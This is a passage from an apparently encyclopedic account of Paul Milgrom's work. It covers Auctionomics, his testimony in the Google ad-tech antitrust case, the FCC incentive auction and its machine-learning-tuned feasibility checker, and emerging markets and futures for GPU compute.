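(p′ − p) · (x′ − x) ≤ 0,

where the dot means multiplying the changes licence type by licence type and adding them up. A bidder therefore cannot shift its demand towards the licences whose prices have risen most. Anyone who really prefers x at the old prices and x′ at the new ones satisfies this condition automatically.

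Ofcom, the British regulator, adopted a variant in 2008 that replaced the proxy phase with a single round of sealed package bids, and several other countries followed. The complexity makes it hard for bidders to predict what they will pay, and small companies that could together beat a large package bid may each wait for the others to raise their offers. The FCC has allowed package bids only sparingly, for example on one block of its 2008 sale.

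### Auctionomics

During the financial crisis, Milgrom talked to the US Treasury about an auction for banks' distressed assets and needed a company to do the work. According to Albergotti (2024) in *The Nobel-, Emmy-winning genius who became Google's star antitrust witness*, Milgrom invited Silvia Console Battilana, a doctoral student he had worked with, to coffee in Palo Alto and asked her to run the company. The auction never happened. Axios' *The little-known company dominating market design* dates the founding of Auctionomics to 2008.

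The company's first client was Vodafone, which wanted help bidding in spectrum auctions that used Milgrom's own format. Auctionomics used machine learning to simulate these auctions and, according to Albergotti, lowered the price Vodafone paid. It later helped develop auctions for rough diamonds, New Zealand milk powder, Chilean fishing rights and Australian slot-machine licences. In Australia, it also helped uncover collusion. Two teams in different countries write its software separately, so that the company can find errors by comparing their results.

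Auctionomics designs markets and also advises companies that bid in them. Axios reports that a significant part of its business is advising on how to game auctions legally, investigating suspicious bidding, or helping governments to prevent both. Experience in one role helps in the other, but the interests conflict, because what a bidder saves in a public auction usually reduces the seller's revenue. Milgrom had earlier advised SpectrumCo, a group of cable companies, in the FCC's 2006 sale. *Winning Play in Spectrum Auctions* (2009), which he wrote with Jeremy Bulow and Jonathan Levin, reports that SpectrumCo bought nationwide coverage for about a third less than established companies paid. The advice succeeded, but the auction format should have kept the prices of similar licences closer. Most of the firm's work is confidential, so outsiders can seldom check its effect.

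### The Google case

In September 2024 Milgrom testified for Google in the US government's case accusing it of monopolising online advertising technology. Google owns AdX, an exchange that auctions advertising space, and DFP, the software publishers use to sell that space. It also runs tools that bid on behalf of advertisers.

The government's expert on auctions, Professor Ravi, criticised several of Google's rules. "First look" let AdX buy space before other exchanges could compete, and "last look" gave AdX the price it had to beat before it bid. According to AdExchanger, Ravi said that such features "seem to have been designed to advantage Google's own products over others". He also criticised Project Poirot, which from 2016 lowered the bids that one of Google's buying tools sent to rival exchanges. An internal Google document showed that the win rate of one of those exchanges, Rubicon,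 then fell by 10%.

Milgrom replied that the government had misread the changes and that they were the right choices given the technology of the time. Judge Leonie Brinkema asked him why a bidder who offers $7 and beats a bid of $3 should not pay $7. He answered that the bidder would not have offered $7 under such a rule. Tom Blakely, an observer whose account appears in *Milgrom testifies in Google's defense* (2024), called him a "formidable witness".

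Brinkema nevertheless ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied DFP to AdX. She rejected the government's claim about a third market, advertiser ad networks. Milgrom's answer about second-price bidding was correct, but it could not settle whether Google, which acted for both buyers and sellers and also ran the exchange, had set the rules in its own favour.

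On 2 September 2026 Brinkema rejected the government's requests that Google sell AdX and publish DFP's auction logic as open-source code, according to Rijo (2026), in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*. She called a sale "neither realistic nor needed", as TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reported. For six years, DFP must instead work with rival exchanges as it does with AdX, and Google's main buying tool must not favour Google's own products. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, criticised the judge for playing down evidence that Google had replaced one unfair tactic with another. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) quotes court documents in which the Justice Department warned that Google could still manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult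 to detect". The remedies' success now depends largely on the court's monitor and technical committee.

### The incentive auction

Auctionomics shared a technical Emmy with the FCC in 2024 for the design of the incentive auction of 2016–17, which bought spectrum from television stations and sold it to wireless companies. The design linked a reverse auction, in which stations competed to give up their channels for the lowest payment, to a forward auction, in which wireless companies competed to buy the frequencies. The step between them, called repacking, assigned the stations that stayed on air to fewer channels without interference.

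The FCC could not know in advance how much spectrum was worth moving, so it started with a high target and cut it until the buyers' money covered the cost. For the first target, 126 MHz, the stations wanted $86.4 billion and the wireless companies offered about $23 billion. Targets of 114 and 108 MHz also failed. At 84 MHz the cost dropped to just over $10 billion, largely because the lower target left more channels for stations that refused to sell, and the auction could close.

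The sale raised about $19.8 billion. The FCC paid over $10 billion of this to 175 stations, and more than $7 billion went to the Treasury. The FCC records winning bids of $19.3 billion after discounts for small and rural companies, and lists 2,776 of the 2,912 licences as sold. The auction transferred a third less spectrum than its first target, but all the stations that sold did so voluntarily.

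The reverse half was a descending clock auction, in which the prices offered to stations fell round by round until each station accepted or left. A station that left stayed on air and needed a channel. Before any station's price was cut, software called the feasibility checker tested whether that station could still fit alongside those that had already left. If it could not, its price froze and the FCC bought it at that price.

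Suppose one channel remains for three stations. Station B interferes with both A and C, which do not interfere with each other. Staying on air is worth 4 to A, 5 to B and 4 to C. If the FCC offers all three the same falling price, B leaves the auction first, at 5, and takes the channel. A and C no longer fit, so the FCC buys both at 5 each, spending 10 on stations worth 8 to their owners.

Now suppose the FCC offers B twice the clock price because B blocks two stations. A and C leave the auction when the clock reaches 4, and they can share the channel. B no longer fits, so the FCC buys it for 8, but the value lost is only 5. The FCC's actual price formula followed this idea by offering more to stations that would block many others, and to stations that reached more viewers. Such multipliers do not always give the best result. If A, B and C were worth 4, 6 and 1, doubling B's price would still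 remove B, at a loss of 6, although removing A and C would lose only 5.

Milgrom and Ilya Segal analysed auctions of this kind in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (2020). The owner of a single station should stay in until the price no longer exceeds the station's value. Leaving earlier gives up a possible profit, while staying longer risks a sale at a loss and cannot bring a better offer, because prices never rise. The owner does not need to know anything about other stations or understand the software.

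An owner of several stations can make more money by withholding one. Suppose three stations all interfere with one another, only one channel remains, and the price starts at 10. One company owns two of the stations, worth 2 and 4, and another owner has the third, worth 5. If everyone bids truthfully, the third station leaves at 5 and the company sells both of its stations at that price, for a profit of 4. If the company instead withdraws its more valuable station at the start, the price for the other two freezes at 10. The company then makes a profit of 8 on the one station it sells, and the FCC's bill doubles from 10 to 20.

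Ulrich Doraszelski, Katja Seim, Michael Sinkinson and Peichun Wang examined this incentive in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (2017) by simulating the reverse auction with estimated station values. Many owners held more than one station, and a few investment firms had bought dozens before the auction. In the simulations, withholding could raise the total paid to stations by between 13.5% and 42.4%. These results do not prove that any particular owner withheld a station.

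## Computation, machine learning and markets for AI

Milgrom's work came to involve computer science through the incentive auction, whose feasibility checker had to test tens of thousands of times whether one more station could still fit on air.

In its simplest form, the problem is to colour a graph. Each station is a dot, and a line joins any two stations that would interfere on the same channel. Each channel is a colour, and the task is to colour every dot so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. The problem is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking*, counted 2,990 American and Canadian stations in the FCC's version and more than 2.5 million forbidden combinations of stations and channels.

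### Why the FCC did not look for the best answer

An ideal auction would keep the most valuable possible set of stations on air and pay the sellers by Vickrey's rule. To set the payment for each station sold, the FCC would have to compute how much value the other stations keep if that station sells and how much they keep if it stays on air. The payment would be the difference.

Milgrom and Tadelis (2018), in *How Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Can Impact Market Design*, explained why this would not have worked. With roughly 2,000 stations, a 1% error in either total equals the value of 20 average stations, and the whole error goes into one owner's payment. They imagined the FCC having to send broadcasters a letter that promoted a Nobel-winning procedure but admitted that the calculations might be wrong.

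The descending clock auction needs only yes-or-no answers about whether a station fits, and it still works if some checks fail. If the feasibility checker runs out of time, the auction treats the station as one that does not fit, freezes its price and buys it. Honest bidding remains the best policy for the owner of a single station, but the FCC may pay too much or buy a station it did not need. Milgrom and Tadelis estimated from early simulations that each 1% of checks that failed would add about 1.5%, or $150 million, to the cost of buying stations. The checks had to run one after another, and the FCC wanted to process all the stations at least twice a day, so each check had a limit of one minute.

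### Building the feasibility checker

A team led by Kevin Leyton-Brown at the University of British Columbia wrote the checker for Auctionomics. The company wanted it to solve 99% of problems within that minute. The team turned each problem into a list of true-or-false statements, such as "station 5 is on channel 20", and rules about which statements can be true together. A problem that included all the stations had about 73,000 statements and 2.9 million rules.

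Many general programs, called SAT solvers, already existed for problems in this form. The best of the 20 that the team tried solved only 80% of the hard cases within a minute. All 20 running side by side solved 82%, so they must have failed on mostly the same cases. Two leading commercial optimisation programs solved fewer than half.

The team picked two solvers with many adjustable settings. One searches systematically and can prove that no arrangement exists. The other starts from a complete arrangement and keeps changing it to remove conflicts, which is often quicker but can never prove that a set of stations does not fit. The team then added shortcuts that suit the auction:

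- Only one station is new in each check. The checker can therefore keep most of the previous arrangement, move only the new station and its neighbours, and widen the circle if that fails.
- Some stations will fit wherever the others go, so the checker can ignore them. It can also split the map into areas that do not affect each other.
- If a set of stations fits, so does every smaller set within it. If a set does not fit, no larger set containing it fits either. One stored result can therefore answer a huge number of later questions.

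Together these choices gave 191 settings, far too many to try in every combination, so the team used machine learning to search them:

1. Simulate the auction many times to produce realistic problems, about 1.4 million in all.
2. Run a solver on some of these problems with different settings and record how long it takes.
3. Train a statistical model to predict the solver's speed from its settings.
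4. Test the settings with the largest expected improvement, taking into account how uncertain the prediction is.
5. Add the result to the data and repeat until the time budget runs out.

Because different problems suit different methods, the team tuned a second solver to do well where the first was slow, and repeated this until it had eight. The solvers run in parallel on an ordinary eight-core workstation.

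On 10,000 hard problems from newly simulated auctions, the finished checker solved 87.7% within a second and 96.0% within a minute. That is below the 99% target, but fewer than 3% of all problems were hard. In the rest, the new station could take a free channel. The checker solved 99.9% of all problems in the national simulations.

Auctions that used the crudest possible checker, which never moves a station that already has a channel, cost 3.55 times as much on average, even though it solved 98.0% of all problems. Milgrom and Tadelis's estimate of $150 million for each 1% of failures can therefore be roughly right only if it counts hard problems alone.

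Newman and colleagues also compared the clock auction with the optimum for 218 stations around New York, a set small enough for a computer to solve exactly. The clock auction lost 4.8% more station value than the optimum and paid 24% less than Vickrey's rule would have. Nobody can make this comparison for the whole country because the optimum is too hard to compute.

### Rerunning the auction with different rules

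The FCC has held only one incentive auction, so there is no other to compare it with. In *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*, Newman, Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues instead simulated the buying half of the auction. They drew a value for each station, then ran the auction with the same values under different sets of rules. Most experiments used 50 sets of values. They measured the FCC's total payments and the value lost, meaning what the stations that sold had been worth to their owners.

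The results depend on what the stations were worth, which outsiders cannot observe, so the study used two models of value. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design*, a chapter by the same four people, including Leyton-Brown and Milgrom, describes both. The first model comes from Doraszelski and his co-authors' work on withheld stations. It takes the higher of the station's value as a business and the value of its licence and tower. The second uses the real bids, which the FCC released two years after the auction. An owner who accepts one price and refuses the next reveals that the station's value lies between them. The model fits a distribution of value per viewer to these limits and multiplies a random draw from it by the population the station reaches.

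| Change in the rules | Cost, business model | Cost, bid model | Value lost, business model | Value lost, bid model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out VHF channels | +23% | +32% | +5% | +12% |
| Give every station the same opening price | nearly +50% | −12% | +25% | −6% |
| Run four stages instead of starting at the final target | +50% | +19% | +26% | +14% |

The first row concerns the FCC's decision to let UHF stations move to the less desirable VHF channels for a smaller payment, and to buy out some VHF stations to make room, even though wireless companies wanted only UHF channels. This lowered the cost under both models but complicated bidding, because taking the best offer in each round was no longer obviously the right strategy. In the real auction, only 13% of bids to move into the upper VHF band succeeded. The simulated owners always took the best current offer, so the true saving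 may have been different.

The assumed values matter most in the second row. Owners of stations with small audiences formed a coalition to fight the lower opening prices that the FCC's formula gave them. The idea behind those prices goes back to Myerson, who showed that a buyer can save money by offering less to sellers who are likely to accept less. The formula worked well under the business model when the auction included VHF channels. Under the bid model, every alternative in the study beat it on average. The case for paying small stations less is therefore weak, although results under the bid model varied widely across simulations.

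The third row shows the extra cost of starting with too high a target. A station that leaves the auction during an early stage keeps its guaranteed place on air, even if a different set of stations would suit a later target better. Without VHF channels, the extra cost was only about 5–10%.

As a remedy, Newman and colleagues proposed that the FCC first hold the sale to wireless companies at each target, then stop buying stations as soon as the cost passed what those companies had offered. In simulations without VHF channels, this came within about 1% of an auction that started at the right target. In the real auction, the payments due after the first round already exceeded $50 billion, more than twice what the wireless companies later offered, so the first stage, which took a month, could have ended in one round. The simulations rest on only four real observations of what wireless companies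 would pay, one for each target the FCC tried.

The clearest result was that replacing the custom feasibility checker with the best existing solver raised both cost and value lost by 22–45% on average. The custom checker did better in every simulation. Giving it more time changed the results by only about 1%, so there was little left to gain from faster computation.

All these simulations assume that each station bids honestly and independently. They do not model owners withholding some of their stations, and such withholding could change the ranking of the designs.

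### Machine learning in other markets

Milgrom and Steven Tadelis, an economist at Berkeley, also described how online marketplaces were using AI in 2018. Some uses were already routine, such as setting minimum prices for advertisements and forecasting demand for electricity. In 2017, Google had introduced a tool that bids automatically on advertisers' behalf. Milgrom and Tadelis's more detailed examples, several from Tadelis's research, concern trust and search.

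Ratings on eBay told buyers little, because the average seller had 99.4% positive feedback. Tadelis and two co-authors therefore searched the messages that buyers sent after a sale for words such as "annoyed" and "damaged". By other measures, 4% of sales went badly when the buyer sent no message, 13% when the message was neutral and more than a third when it was negative. Sellers with a larger share of negative messages in the past were also more likely to disappoint their next customer. This measure is useful only while sellers do not respond to it. As in Milgrom and Holmström's multitask model, rewarding one measure of good service could lead sellers to improve the measure rather than the service, for example by steering complaints away from eBay's message system.

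In 2012, the Chinese marketplace Taobao let sellers pay buyers for feedback. Taobao's software decided whether a comment was informative enough to earn the payment, and negative comments could qualify as easily as positive ones. A seller of bad goods would be paying for bad reviews, so offering to pay became a sign of quality. Buyers left more feedback, and the researchers found no sign of bias in the additional comments.

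The benefits are less clear in the example of the travel site Orbitz. In 2012 it found that Mac users spent up to 30% more a night on hotels, and it began showing them costlier options. This helps customers who want expensive rooms but hurts those who are just less careful about price. Milgrom and Tadelis left open which effect is larger, yet concluded that AI promised "widespread benefits for all of us". Their examples better support the narrower claim that AI helps a marketplace do what its owner wants.

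In the later chapter, Leyton-Brown and colleagues were more cautious. Machine learning finds patterns in data from existing markets, while a designer wants to know what would happen under rules that nobody has tried. Simulation is one way to find out, and unlike proofs, it improves as computers get faster. The chapter's simulations still took 200 to 300 years of processor time, including reruns to fix bugs.

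The chapter also suggests several uses for large language models. They could ask bidders what they want and turn the answers into formal bids, negotiate for them, or stand in for people in cheap experiments. The last idea has the same problem, since a model trained on past behaviour may be a poor guide to how people act under new rules. The chapter also lists markets that AI creates. Designers will have to decide, for instance, how to price access to a model when better answers cost more to produce, and how to stop companies from manipulating which products a model recommends.

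### A market for compute

In July 2025 Auctionomics and OneChronos announced a plan for a financial market in compute, the processing capacity that AI systems need, most of it on graphics chips (GPUs). OneChronos already uses combinatorial auctions in its trading system for American shares. The new market would trade forwards, contracts in which a buyer and a seller agree now on the price of capacity to be provided later. These could protect AI companies against rising rents and data centre owners against falling ones. Such trades are consistent with Milgrom and Stokey's theorem, because each side is reducing a risk. The two companies eventually want participants to be able to bid for bundles that include electricity and energy storage.

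In *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, Salmon (2025) explained why a compute market needs combinatorial bids. One customer needs an unbroken stretch of time, while another can pause if somebody else has an urgent job. A customer may prefer Nvidia's B200 chips but accept more hours on the older H100 for slightly less money.

Suppose one B200 cluster and two H100 clusters are free next week. Company A would pay $10,000 for the B200 cluster or $9,000 for both H100 clusters, but does not need all three. Company B can use only the B200 cluster and would pay $8,000. If A rents the B200 cluster, the H100 clusters sit idle and the chips produce $10,000 of value. If A can submit both offers on the condition that only one is accepted, the auction can assign the H100 clusters to A and the B200 cluster to B, for a total of $17,000.

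Milgrom, who sits on OneChronos's scientific advisory board, became interested partly because Stanford colleagues told him that GPUs were hard to get. In Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market*, he said the market would help people "monetize their inventory, finance their investments, and manage their risk". He compared GPUs to wheat, which became tradable on a large scale only after railways had grain cars.

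The first obstacle is defining what is for sale. Buyers think in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes, while sellers think in clusters of chips over a period of time. Auctionomics says it has found a standard unit, but Milgrom would not explain it, calling it "part of the magic sauce". Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether it solves the problem. The second obstacle is getting enough companies to take part, and OneChronos would not name any that had signed up.

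A reader of the Upstarts article raised a third objection, that few people would want to bet on a rise in GPU rents because rents tend to fall. But a forward price can already include an expected fall, so the demand for such bets depends on whether people are unsure how fast rents will move. They have reason to be unsure, because Computable's *Buy GPU hours for the exact weeks you need* (2026) warns customers of another 40% jump in the price of H100s.

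In September 2025, Salmon wrote that the two companies were hinting at an imminent launch. It is unclear whether the market had opened by December 2026. Other companies have moved faster on a smaller scale. Compute Exchange told Upstarts Media that it had held a GPU auction earlier in 2025. Computable, a start-up, took bids until 31 July 2026 in a first-price sealed auction of H100 machines by the week. Each bidder named a number of machines, the weeks and a price.

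### Futures without the chips

CME, the Chicago exchange group, chose a simpler product. In *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, Dina (2026) reported its plan for futures on the rental prices of H100 and B200 chips. According to EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026), each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, about one chip for a month, and settles in cash, so the buyer still has to find the chips itself. An AI company that buys a contract at $2.00 an hour receives $365 if the price index ends at $2.50, which offsets its higher rent, and pays $365 if the index ends at $1.50.

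These futures don't need a combinatorial auction because every contract is the same, but they also solve fewer problems. Jasper Zhang, who runs the computing company Hyperbolic, pointed out that a company can protect itself against higher rents and still be stuck paying for machines it no longer needs.

Because the futures settle in cash, their payouts depend on the index, and most GPU rents are set in private contracts. 东方财富网's *美AI算力期货市场推出遇阻* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that some people in the industry distrust indices built from unverified quotes on thinly traded platforms. A large supplier might also be able to move the index. On 21 September the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American regulator, extended its review of CME's contracts to 9 November, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, had already complained about the length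 of the review because the prediction market Kalshi was offering a similar product, according to Bautzer's *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (2026). In November the regulator decided to take at least another 60 days, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), which puts the first trades in early 2027 at the earliest.
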